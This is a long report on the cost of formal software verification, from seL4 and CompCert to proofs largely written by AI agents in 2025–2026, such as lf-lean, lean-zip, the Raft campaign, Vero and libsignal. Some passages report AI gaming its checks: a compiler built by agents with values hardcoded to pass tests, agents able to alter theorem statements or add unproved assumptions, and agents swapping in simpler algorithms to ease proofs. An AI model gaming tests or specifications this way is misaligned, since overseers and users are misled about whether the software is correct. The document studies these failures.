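Theorem Labs, a company that works on AI-written proofs, surveyed a wider range of projects in *lf-lean*, published in February 2026. Jason Gross and colleagues collected verification projects from 2008 to 2022 and divided each project's lines of verified implementation by the combined effort on code, specification and proof. The median was 2,558 lines per person-year.

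A project had to meet three conditions:

- It reported a substantial machine-checked result, for instance in Rocq, Isabelle, F* or Dafny.
- Its papers, technical reports or official documentation gave enough numbers.
- It was an identifiable verification effort, as opposed to work on tools or pure theory.

Different versions of a program could enter separately, as CompCert's original and extended versions did.

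The median is nearly four times the highest rate for seL4's first proof and more than eight times the lowest. Rates vary widely among the projects, which Theorem Labs plots on a scale that reaches 12,000 lines per person-year. Part of the spread probably comes from accounting, since counting only the effort spent on the refinement proofs more than doubles seL4's rate. The definition of a verified line matters even more. Counting all 42,000 lines of Rocq in the first CompCert, instead of the roughly 5,900 that make up the compiler, would multiply its rate by seven.

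Theorem Labs' own use of the median shows how easily different line counts can be confused. The company estimates that people would have needed 2.5 person-years to write the 215,000 lines of proof in lf-lean, its machine-made translation of a textbook. At the median of 2,558 lines per person-year, those lines would take 84 person-years. The estimate fits the textbook's 6,000 lines of statements instead, which would take 2.3 person-years.

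The survey does not establish that productivity rose over time. Theorem Labs plots the projects by year but reports only one median for the whole period, and warns that the mix of fields and proof assistants makes even that median uncertain. A later project might show higher productivity because a solver did more of the proving or because the team proved a weaker property. The median would be lower if the survey included projects that never finished, such as Verisoft XT, which gave up on proving the functional correctness of Hyper-V.

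At the median rate, a million lines would take about 390 person-years, which is less than Hoare and Misra budgeted. Their budget was therefore reasonable for software of typical difficulty, if a line takes the same effort in a large program as in a small one.

### How proof length depends on the statement

Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, an overview of the group's research on planning such projects, describes the problem of estimating how long a proof will be, given a specification and a correct implementation. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, using 15,018 lemmas (proved statements, most of them steps towards a larger theorem) with about 215,000 lines of proof. They found that a proof's length grows with the square of the size of its statement.

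The result depends on the study's measure of size. *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018), a doctoral thesis that extends the study, defines the size of a statement as the number of different definitions needed to write it, including the definitions those depend on. Suppose the statement is "sort(A) is in ascending order", where sort is defined using swap and ≤, and ascending order is defined using ≤. Its size is 4, for sort, swap, ≤ and ascending order, because ≤ counts only once. (A real count would also include the definitions behind swap and ≤.) A one-line statement can be very large by this measure. seL4's upper refinement theorem depends on 2,398 definitions, because it refers to two complete specifications of the kernel.

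Proof size is the number of lines, not counting definitions, needed to state and prove a lemma and all the other lemmas it relies on within the same project.

Some statements mention definitions that their proofs never use. For example, "C or not C" is true whatever C means, so its proof takes one step even if C is built from 303 definitions. The size of the statement would then be 305, counting "or" and "not". Matichuk therefore also calculated an idealised size, which leaves out every definition the proof does not use and is 2 in this example. Across the six projects, R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 with the original measure and from 0.69 to 0.94 with the idealised one.

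The idealised measure explains finished proofs better, but nobody can calculate it until the proof is finished. Matichuk therefore presents the result as an explanation of existing proofs, not yet as a way to predict new ones. Klein and colleagues hope that an experienced engineer could estimate the idealised size beforehand by leaving out obviously irrelevant definitions.

A plausible reason for the quadratic growth is that every operation in a kernel has to preserve every invariant. A kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants has 100 cases to prove, and one with 20 of each has 400. The seL4 team had already suspected that its total effort was quadratic in the size of the kernel.

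Matichuk acknowledges that no such rule can hold for every program. Fermat's Last Theorem is short to state, and a programmer could turn it into a short program that is as hard to verify as the theorem is to prove. Another program might contain 100,000 lines of complicated code that it never runs, and its proof would be trivial. A later study of the whole Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of work in Isabelle, found a good quadratic fit (R² above 0.7) for only about 50 of some 200 entries. But Klein and colleagues report that software verification was the most common subject among the entries with the best fit.

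### From lemmas to whole systems

Heiser goes beyond the data and expects the proof of a whole system to grow with the square of the size of its specification. He argues that the work of preserving an invariant depends on how much state can affect the code and how much other code can change that state. Both increase with the size of the system. He expects the same of solver-based verifiers, although Matichuk and colleagues studied only proofs written in a proof assistant.

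Three findings support extrapolating from lemmas to systems. Proof size grows with the square of statement size, effort grows linearly with proof size, and specification size grows linearly with code size. The last finding comes from a comparison of seL4's operations. Together they imply that effort grows with the square of code size. But Klein and colleagues point out that the three studies measured different things. One counted lines of specification for each operation, another counted definitions in each lemma, and nobody has shown that these measures rise together.

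Matichuk's figures allow a partial test. For each project, the thesis gives the size of the main theorem and a curve fitted to all the lemmas. The main theorem is the closest thing in the data to a whole system, so its proof should lie close to the curve. The last two columns of the table compare the proof length the curve predicts with the actual length.

| Project | Lemmas | R² | Idealised size of main theorem | Proof lines from curve | Actual proof lines |
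|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, invariants of the abstract specification | 2,790 | 0.94 | 949 | 34,900 | 32,200 |
| seL4, upper refinement | 4,143 | 0.80 | 1,746 | 57,100 | 67,900 |
| seL4, integrity | 724 | 0.89 | 1,083 | 6,100 | 8,100 |
| seL4, confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.73 | 1,323 | 9,200 | 19,600 |
| JinjaThreads, a Java-like language | 5,215 | 0.69 | 453 | 16,900 | 39,800 |
| SAT solvers, which search for solutions to logical formulas | 481 | 0.80 | 57 | 9,200 | 21,800 |

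In five of the six projects, the main theorem needed more proof than the curve predicts, and in three it needed more than twice as much. So within a project, the square rule doesn't seem to overestimate how much more proof the complete theorem needs than its lemmas.

A quadratic fitted to one project does not predict proof sizes in another. The theorem about SAT solvers depends on 57 definitions and took 21,800 lines to prove, while seL4's integrity theorem depends on 1,083 and took 8,100. The coefficient of the squared term is almost 700 times as large for the SAT solvers as for seL4's integrity proof. To estimate the size of the proof for a new kind of program, someone has to prove part of it first to find the coefficient.

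The systems in Heiser's own table give a similarly mixed result. Scaling seL4's proof down by the square of the specification's size gives 20,000 lines for SeKVM, close to the actual 24,000. For CertiKOS it gives 13,500, but the actual proof has 95,000. CertiKOS was the first of the three whose proof covered multiple cores, which may explain some of the excess.

The sample of 15,018 lemmas also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the lemmas are far from independent. A lemma's proof size includes the proofs of every lemma it depends on, directly or indirectly, so two large lemmas from the same project may share most of their lines. Four of the six projects are about the same kernel.

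### Dividing a system into modules

If the square rule does hold for whole systems, dividing a system into modules should make it much cheaper to verify. Heiser gives a short derivation. Let S be the size of the specification, V the cost of verifying the whole system, and c a constant. Suppose the system splits into k independent modules of equal size:

```
whole system:      V = c × S²
one module:        c × (S / k)²  =  V / k²
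all k modules:     k × (V / k²)  =  V / k
```

Dividing a system into ten equal, independent modules would therefore cut the proof effort to a tenth. If a system had a specification ten times as long as seL4's, or 49,000 lines, the square rule implies a proof a hundred times as long as seL4's 165,000 lines, or 16.5 million lines. At 15,000 lines per person-year, that proof would take 1,100 person-years. Ten independent modules, each the size of seL4, would need ten proofs of 165,000 lines, or 1.65 million lines in total, which would take 110 person-years.

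Heiser calls the derivation "vastly over-simplified". Modules are rarely of equal size, their specifications are larger in total than the specification of the whole, and somebody has to prove that the modules work together. The table shows how much of the saving might remain under some invented assumptions. Its last two rows treat the square as a count of pairs of parts that could affect each other. If ten modules were fully independent, nobody would need to prove anything about the 90% of pairs that cross module boundaries. In practice, some of those pairs still need a proof.

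| System with ten times seL4's specification | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| undivided | 16.5 million | 1,100 |
| ten independent modules | 1.65 million | 110 |
| ten modules, each specification 50% longer | 3.7 million | 250 |
| ten modules, a tenth of the pairs across boundaries still matter | 3.1 million | 210 |
| ten modules, half of the pairs across boundaries still matter | 9.1 million | 610 |

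Longer specifications alone would not cancel the benefit of splitting a system into ten modules unless they more than tripled in length. Connections between modules are a bigger threat. If half of the pairs of parts in different modules still matter to the proof, the split saves less than half the work.

seL4 is close to the worst case. Heiser jokingly defines a microkernel as what remains "when you pull all the easy bits out of the kernel", and much of the proof effort went into invariants that apply to all of it. Klein makes the same point about microkernels and expects application code, and even operating-system code outside the kernel, to suit modular proofs better. The square rule may therefore be too pessimistic for ordinary software, since most of the evidence for it comes from a program that is unusually hard to divide.

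CompCert suggests that some large programs do divide well, since each further pass of the compiler added a roughly constant amount of work. The cost of such a program grows linearly, and this is compatible with the square rule. If designers keep every module at the same size m and add more modules as the system grows, then k = S / m, and the total becomes:

```
V / k  =  c × S² × (m / S)  =  c × m × S
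```

The total effort is now proportional to S, and the effort per line depends on module size. A forecast may therefore depend more on the size of the largest indivisible part than on the length of the whole program. The square rule in *A Strange Attractor* treats all of Linux as one such part.

Verifying seL4's 7,500 lines took 11 person-years. If we scale up from that figure and assume that specifications grow in proportion to code, verifying a million lines of C would take about 196,000 person-years as one indivisible program, but about 1,470 as 133 independent modules the size of seL4.

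## How language models write proofs, and what they saved in the first projects

The seL4 team wrote about 15,000 lines of proof per person-year by hand. In several projects from late 2025 to summer 2026, language models wrote most of the proof. The developers' own estimates of how much human work this saved range from about fourfold to 350-fold. Each estimate uses a different baseline, and people still had to work out many of the hard ideas in some projects but hardly any in others.

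### The propose-and-check loop

The loop needs a language model, a proof assistant and a statement that the model may not change. Here is a simplified run for max, the function that returns the larger of x and y:

```
to prove    result >= x
attempt 1   the result is x, and x >= x
Lean        case x > y:   proved
            case x <= y:  the result is y; still to prove: y >= x
attempt 2   case x > y:   as before
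            case x <= y:  y >= x follows from x <= y
Lean        accepted
```

After the first attempt, Lean reports the case the model missed and what remains to be proved there. De Moura argues that AI systems can learn more from this step-by-step feedback than from an automatic solver that only returns pass or fail.

The details of the loop make a large difference. In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested models on 423 small Lean specifications with gaps where the code and proof belonged. In the simplest setup, the model received only its last failed attempt and the errors, and extended reasoning was turned off. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks this way in five attempts. When Yao turned on extended reasoning, gave the same model all its earlier attempts and let it search Mathlib for useful lemmas, it solved 60.3%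 within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty.

Progress was uneven on the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of them after 20 calls and 42 after 30. Yao suggests the model may extend its first strategy for a long time before trying a better one. But a version that explored several strategies in parallel solved only 67.8% of all the tasks within 50 calls.

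Extra attempts are safe because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being right. Fifty attempts would then have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of producing at least one valid proof, and the failures would use up only computing time. Now suppose a model writes ordinary programs with the same 5% success rate, and the tests miss 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 50 correct programs and 48 wrong ones would pass, so almost half of the accepted programs would be wrong. More attempts would not improve that share. As an example, De Moura cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks and that contains fixed values chosen to satisfy the tests.

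An agent can still cheat by changing the statement, adding an unproved assumption or leaving a gap that Lean only warns about, so Yao's setup rejects any submission that contains a known trick of this kind.

Proofs are also easy to divide among agents. One agent can assume a lemma and use it while another is still proving it. If both proofs pass, they fit together, because the proof that uses the lemma depends only on the lemma's statement. Two programs that pass their own tests can still fail when combined.

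### lf-lean

Theorem Labs used this division of labour in lf-lean, its translation of the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. The book, an introduction to programming and proof, contains 1,276 statements. Agents had to translate each one and prove that the translation matched the original. Normally a person would have to specify what "correct" means for each piece of code, but here a tool called rocq-dove generated all the specifications:

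1. rocq-dove reads a Rocq statement and generates the theorem that any faithful translation must satisfy.
2. An agent writes the Lean version.
3. A converter turns the Lean version back into Rocq, so that the two can be compared in one language.
4. The agent proves in Rocq that the original and the converted version match.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the right theorem and adds no assumptions. If it fails, the agent tries again.

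Two data types match if every value of either type can be converted to the other and back without changing. For theorems, rocq-dove also requires the two statements to have the same structure, with matching parts. Without this requirement, any two true statements would match, so "True" would count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct".

More than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and some have up to 61 dependencies. When a model had to translate a statement together with its dependencies, the number of successes fell by about two-thirds with each additional dependency, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. Theorem Labs therefore gave the agents finished translations of the dependencies and asked them to translate one new statement at a time.

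The agents translated and proved 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and held up the other 33. People solved those six by hand in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. Length was the best predictor of difficulty. Theorem Labs rated 93% of the statements with two to four new lines of code as easy, but only half of those with 14 to 16, and none of those with 20 or more.

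The claimed 350-fold saving compares those 15 hours with the company's estimate that manual proof would take 2.5 person-years. The company based that estimate on a median rate for verified code, so it applies to the textbook's 6,000 lines but not to the 215,000 lines of proof. At seL4's rate for proof, 215,000 lines would take about 14 person-years, and the saving would be around 2,000-fold.

However, people would probably have written a shorter proof, because the agents' Lean code is about four times as long as the Rocq original. If the agents' proofs are longer by the same factor, people would have needed about 54,000 lines, or 3.6 person-years at seL4's rate. The estimate of 2.5 person-years is therefore plausible despite its implausible derivation.

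More importantly, the 15 hours exclude the work of building rocq-dove and the agents' other tools. If that took one person-year (an invented figure), the saving on this textbook would be only about 2.5-fold. The saving would grow if Theorem Labs reused the tools on other Rocq projects, as it intends to. The comparison also leaves out computing costs. The models wrote about seven million lines of Rocq proof along the way, or 33 for every line in the final count.

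Theorem Labs also uses lf-lean to argue that verified programming is catching up with ordinary programming. It adapts a measure from the research organisation METR called the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Its plot shows METR's results for ordinary software by release date, alongside four sets of verified tasks: AlphaVerus, FVAPPS, Verina and lf-lean. For these, the company timed people on the hardest problems that AI had solved. It counted only the time to write the program, not the proof, so that both series would measure how much working software AI can produce.

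The company first drew a curve through the three older sets, assuming the same growth rate as for ordinary software. It then fitted a new curve to all four sets, and this curve rises faster than the one for ordinary software.

This is weak evidence of catching up, because the steeper curve depends on lf-lean alone. Measuring a system by the hardest problem it has solved also gives a higher result than measuring it by the tasks it completes half the time. And ordinary programming has advanced since then. The plot's scale ends at five hours, while Yao reports a METR time horizon of around fourteen hours for the leading models by May 2026.

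### lean-zip, Move and SymCrypt

lf-lean's specifications came from an existing text. In lean-zip, the Lean version of the compression library zlib, agents also wrote a usable program. Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, ran the experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), a set of slides, puts the work at about 660 sessions.

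The agents first wrote a readable implementation in Lean and ran zlib's existing tests on it. They then proved the theorem about compressing and decompressing data, and started on a faster version with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one. De Moura explains that the agents picked the theorem's one-gigabyte limit because it was enough to finish the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. A later version replaces the limit with a maximum size the user chooses.

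*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher had another agent look for bugs in lean-zip, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 testing programs for about 19 hours. It found a memory error in Lean's runtime, caused by an addition that overflows. The runtime reserves 24 + n bytes to store n bytes, and a 64-bit number wraps round to zero after 2^64 − 1. If a file's declared size is 2^64 − 1 bytes, the runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes and then tries to read the declared amount into them. A 156-byte file is enough to trigger this. The crash in the archive reader also came from using a size declared in a file without checking it. The main theorem would not have ruled out either bug, because it is about data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and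 an attacker can write any file.

No published estimate compares lean-zip with the same work by hand, but there is one for a proof about Move, a language for smart contracts, which are programs that manage assets on a blockchain. Move's borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data, for example by changing data while another part of the program still relies on it. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude Code to prove in Lean that the rules behind a new version of the checker are sound. According to Lean's website, the 39,000-line development took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, which is four to five times as long.

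A forecast would overstate the effect of AI several times over if it attributed to AI the whole difference in pace between Sergey's project and seL4's proof. At 220 working days a year, Sergey's pace was about 318,000 lines per person-year, 21 times the rate for seL4's proof. But the estimate of five to six months without AI implies about 85,000 lines a year, so much of the difference comes from the project, the tools or the person.

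Claude repaired broken proofs, applied established patterns to new cases and handled routine ones. Sergey still had to devise new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an earlier account from the verification company Galois, describes a similar division of work. Claude completed many complex steps but needed an expert as "project manager". In a talk about the project, *Mechanising a Regex-Based Borrow Checker* (Sergey, 2026), Sergey lists fast proof repair as a benefit because designers can change the rules and quickly see whether the proof still works.

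The Move proof is about the rules of a language, so it adds little to the record of verified code. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) also describes a working checker, written in Lean and tested against the Move compiler that programmers use. Like Amazon's engine for Cedar, that production compiler has been compared with a verified model but has not itself been proved correct.

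Microsoft is rewriting its cryptographic library SymCrypt in Rust and verifying the code that will run. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean functions. Rust's compiler already rules out many memory errors, so the team can concentrate on proving that the code computes the right results. Engineers write ordinary Rust and keep optimising it for new processors, and the team adapts the proofs. Son Ho, who works on the project, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Lean's website gives no line counts or effort figures with this remark, and it does not separate the contribution of language models from that of Aeneas and Lean's own automation.

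That automation also has to stay fast enough as programs get longer. In tests by Lean's developers, the time to process a proof with the standard framework grew faster than the program's length. They built a new framework, SymM, whose running time grew in proportion to length for programs of up to 1,000 repeated steps. They expect that verifying something as large as the Signal messaging software would be too slow without it.

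Other teams have also automated the choice of specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a codebase, decide what to prove and then prove it. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are more informative than the number of theorems, because agents that write their own specifications can choose ones that are easy to prove.

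### The Raft campaign

The largest savings claimed for many agents working in parallel come from the company Bullish. Its trading platform uses Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several servers even if some of them fail. The company's proof about its Raft design still relied on 26 unproved assumptions, which Falda (2026) calls axioms in *Federated Formal Verification*. On 26 April 2026, AI agents eliminated all of them in 17 active hours.

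A coordinating agent started twenty specialist agents in four waves and gave each one separate files to edit. Only six or seven could work at once, because they competed for shared build files. The design was written in a language called TLA+, but the agents could prove a corresponding theorem in another system, usually Rocq, and cite it. The build system then rechecks the cited proof whenever the code changes. Agents had to report their failures, and the coordinator sent those problems to a different tool. The number of assumptions stayed at 26 for the first nine hours while the agents prepared, then fell to zero by the fourteenth hour.

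Falda gives three comparisons:

| Baseline | Cost without the new method | Falda's ratio | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| one specialist removing all 26 assumptions | 5 to 7 person-months | 50 to 60 | the team's own estimate |
| the team's earlier method, per assumption | 30 to 40 hours, against about 30 minutes | about 60 | estimates from similar proofs |
| IronFleet's replicated service | 3.7 person-years | 453 or 635 | published effort |

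The figure of 635 was calculated as if IronFleet's researchers worked eight hours a day, every day of the year, so 453 is more realistic. Even 453 is not a fair measure of speed. Falda points out that IronFleet verified a different protocol and connected its proof to executable code, while Bullish's Java code has only automatic checks that run during tests. The 17 hours also covered only the last gaps in an existing proof, while IronFleet's 3.7 person-years covered the whole project. The ratios of 50 to 60 are more relevant, but they depend on the team's own estimates.

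The campaign also shows how a valid proof can be cited for a false claim. One of the cited Rocq theorems applied only to pairs of server logs with a common ancestor, while the TLA+ statement covered all pairs. The Rocq theorem was true, so the proof checker reported no error. Another tool found a six-step counterexample to the broader statement, and the team added the missing condition. People still have to judge whether each cited theorem matches the statement it is cited for.

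The work that remains for people limits the total saving in all of these projects. If they still have to do a share h of the original work, the saving cannot exceed 1/h, however fast the models are:

```
h = 25%    at most   4 times
h = 10%    at most  10 times
h =  1%    at most 100 times
```

Sergey's work on Move took 20% to 25% of the effort it would have taken without models. A Strange Attractor considered a saving of 3 to 10 times most plausible, and Sergey's saving of four to five times falls within that range. For lf-lean the share was about 0.3%, because rocq-dove generated the specifications and the textbook had already settled the design. A forecast for new software should probably start closer to Move's figure, unless models also choose the proof strategy.

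### Where agents fail as dependencies grow

Successful projects are a biased sample, since few teams publish the proofs their agents could not finish. Benchmark results include the failures too. Nearly all of Yao's tasks have been solved, but they are small and mostly independent of one another.

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 500 theorems from 23 existing Lean projects on software and programming languages. On average, each theorem depends on about 38 definitions and lemmas from elsewhere in its project. The best general model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, proved 41.0% of the theorems when given only the relevant definitions and lemmas, and 34.8% when given as much of the project as fitted into its input. Finding the right lemmas was therefore only a small part of the difficulty.

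Given the whole project as context, Gemini proved 43.7% of the theorems from the 21 ordinary-sized projects but 10.9% of those from the two largest. Failure was more closely associated with long chains of dependencies, where each definition or lemma builds on the one before, than with the number of dependencies.

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, asked agents to complete whole projects. They converted 43 code repositories into Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. A repository counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification within 90 minutes. These were the results for the four configurations:

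| Model | Solved, writing code and proof | Solved, proof only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

When writing both code and proof, the best configuration proved 87.3% of specifications. A repository has 63 specifications on average. If failures were independent, the chance of proving all 63 would be 0.873^63, or about 0.02%, yet the agent completed 63% of the repositories, so the failures must be concentrated in a few of them. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications usually depend on the same few missing invariants. Of the 16 repositories that the best configuration did not finish, nine had more than ten specifications still to prove.

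Ye and colleagues also measured the length of the chain of supporting lemmas in a successful GPT-5.5 proof of each specification, then checked how success in the other runs varied with that length. When the agents had to write the code as well, they proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no supporting lemma but 50.6% of those with a chain of four or more. With the code supplied, the rates were 80.1% and 39.1%. Specifications were also harder when they required reasoning about supplied definitions or repeated calls to the same function, but involving several modules made little difference by itself.

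The successful agents built shared libraries of lemmas. In the solved repositories, about 72% to 74% of the lines of proof were in such lemmas, and nearly every solution used at least one of them for several specifications. Similarly, much of the effort in seL4 went into invariants for the whole kernel.

Letting the agents write the code sometimes made the proof easier. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithm. Such a replacement may be too slow for software that people already use.

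The programs in Vero are small for repositories. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting wrote a median of 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, or about 17 lines of proof per line of code, close to seL4's 19. These counts exclude the supplied definitions, but the agents' code was still less than a hundredth the size of seL4.

These scores underestimate what AI can now prove. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were still writing proofs when their 90 minutes ran out, VeriSoftBench used even older models, and stronger models have come out since. The more lasting finding is that success on separate specifications is a poor predictor of success on a whole program, because a few missing invariants can block many proofs at once.

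## Machine-written proofs for whole libraries in autumn 2026

Between 22 October and 10 November 2026, three teams published proofs, written largely by AI, about compiled code that nobody had designed for verification. The largest collection has about 180 million lines of proof, nearly 140 times as many as seL4 has today. But a typical program in that collection is probably smaller than seL4, and the property the proofs establish can be stated in one sentence.

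### From fuzz tests to theorems

Anthropic carried out the first of these projects with Theorem, the company behind lf-lean. They took their libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, in which a tool generates inputs, runs a program on each one and watches for crashes. A fuzzer can't call a library by itself, so somebody has to write a harness, a short program that passes each input to the library. An invented harness for a compression library might look like this:

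```
int fuzz(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    buffer packed   = compress(data, size);
    buffer unpacked = decompress(packed);
    assert(same(unpacked, data, size));
    return 0;
}
```

The assertion stops the program if the data has changed along the way, so the fuzzer detects this error the same way it detects a crash.

A harness is already most of a specification, because it fixes which functions to call and what counts as a failure. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, describes an automatic conversion of existing harnesses into formal specifications, which Claude then proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property and its limits. In words, each theorem has this form:

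```
for every input smaller than 64 MB:
    the compiled program, run on that input, exits normally,
    with no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion
```

The theorem covers every possible input below 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, while a fuzzer may try billions of them.

Attempting such a proof can also expose bugs. Suppose a library reads a length n from one byte of the input and copies n bytes into a 100-byte buffer. To show that the copy is safe, Claude has to prove that n is at most 100. A byte can hold any number up to 255, so no proof exists, and an input with n = 101 overflows the buffer. A fuzzer might never find this bug if the library first verifies a checksum that generated inputs almost never match.

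According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included logic errors and buffer overflows, one of them in libexpat, a widely used XML parsing library. Anthropic reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. These finds are good evidence that the theorems are not trivial, since fuzzers had already tested the same libraries through the same kind of harness. Similarly, the seL4 team's proof exposed ten times as many bugs in the C code as testing and early use had.

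### How strong the property is

The strength of each theorem depends on what its harness checks. The compression harness asserts that decompressing returns the original data, which is the property that agents proved for lean-zip. Without that assertion, the theorem would require only that neither function crashes, and a decompressor that always returned an empty buffer would satisfy it. Many fuzz harnesses call the library without asserting anything, so most of the 239 theorems probably belong on the curve for memory safety and the absence of run-time errors, a much weaker standard than functional correctness.

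According to OpenNET, Claude also proved something stronger, that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. The standard requires, for example, that the first two bytes of a file, read as one number, be a multiple of 31. The usual opening bytes 120 and 156 give 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876, which is 31 × 996. A decompressor that also accepted 120 and 157 might never crash, but it would violate the standard. This is a proof of functional correctness, though zlib is only a tiny part of Linux. In another experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, using Verus as the verifier.

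The guarantees for the 123 libraries have several limits:

- They apply to particular entry points. An application that calls a library's functions in a different order, or calls functions the harness never reaches, is outside the theorem.
- They apply to inputs under 64 MB. A size calculation that overflows only for a 3 GB file could still be wrong.
- They assume a model of Linux and of RISC-V, an open instruction set for processors.
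- Each program includes its own copy of musl, a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" and link them to glibc, a larger C library, when the program starts.

Because of the last two limits, the verified programs are mostly not the ones people run. The C source may be the same, but a different compiler or C library produces different machine code, and the proof is about the machine code. A bug found in the C source is a bug on every processor, so the fixes carry over more easily than the proofs.

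### How much code the 180 million lines cover

OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, both give the total as about 180 million lines of Rocq. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says Claude wrote a billion lines for the same project. The higher figure may be imprecise, or it may include discarded attempts, which in lf-lean outnumbered the final lines 33 to 1. Both reports of the lower figure appeared the day after the announcement, and that figure is safer to use.

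OpenNET also gives a typical size of about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Proofs for 239 programs of that size would total 143 million lines. The remaining 37 million could come from a few unusually large programs or from lemmas that many proofs share.

To compare these programs with seL4, we have to convert instructions into lines of C. If we assume that one line becomes three to six instructions, a typical program corresponds to 3,000 to 6,000 lines. The proof then has 100 to 200 lines for each line of C, compared with 22 for seL4 in 2009, even though seL4's theorem is much stronger. The new proofs may be longer because a proof about machine code has to follow every register and address, and because people had an incentive to keep their proofs short. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

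By the same conversion, all 239 programs total between 700,000 and 1.4 million lines of C. This total includes the same code many times, because each program contains parts of musl and there are about two entry points per library. The amount of distinct code must be considerably smaller.

Even so, the project resembles Hoare and Misra's planned repository of a million lines. They defined a verified line loosely, and the absence of buffer overflows was enough. By that definition, this one project covered a substantial part of a target for which they had allowed fifteen years.

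The estimated labour saved depends on the baseline. Writing 180 million lines of proof would take 12,000 person-years at the seL4 team's rate of 15,000 lines per person-year. Verifying the same programs would take 280 to 560 person-years at Theorem's median rate for hand-made projects, 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year, and less if repeated code is excluded. The second estimate is more realistic, because human experts would not have written 180 million lines of proof.

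### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, aimed at stronger properties of a single program. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They proved four properties:

- Handshake secrecy: only the two parties learn the key they agree on at the start.
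- Authentication: each party is really communicating with the person it believes it is.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: the conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft of keys.

Forward secrecy and post-compromise security come from a ratchet, a procedure that keeps replacing the key. In simplified form it has two kinds of step:

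```
after each message:      next key = H(current key)
from time to time:       next key = H(current key, fresh secret)
```

H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who steals the eighth key can compute the ninth, but not the seventh, so earlier messages stay secret. Once the two phones mix in a new secret that the thief hasn't seen, the thief can no longer compute later keys. Signal's version, the Triple Ratchet, also mixes in secrets from a key exchange that should resist quantum computers. So does PQXDH, the handshake that sets up the first key.

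Even with a proof about this design, a program could leave the fresh secret out of the calculation. Both phones would still compute the same keys and every message would arrive, so ordinary use would not reveal the loss of post-compromise security. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect protocol-level guarantees with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Earlier proofs about cryptographic code, such as those for HACL*, mostly showed that individual routines compute the right numbers.

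AlphaProof Code has four parts:

1. An agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance. People decide what to prove and approve the result.
2. A formal model defines what each AArch64 instruction does. AArch64 is the 64-bit Arm instruction set, which nearly all smartphones use.
3. A team of agents searches for proofs without human help.
4. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's proof checker confirms that it proves the approved specification.

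The team produced both symbolic and computational proofs. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key, and shows that no sequence of messages lets an attacker obtain a secret. A computational proof treats the attacker as a program with limited computing time, and shows that it has only a negligible chance of succeeding unless it can also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The computational proof assumes less about encryption, but neither proof establishes that the underlying problem is hard.

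### The trusted lines and the human role

The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. That is about 250 lines of proof for every trusted line. seL4's refinement proofs had 34 lines for each line of the abstract specification, but that count leaves out the model of C, which readers also have to trust. Leaving the processor model out of DeepMind's 26,000 lines too would widen the gap between the two ratios.

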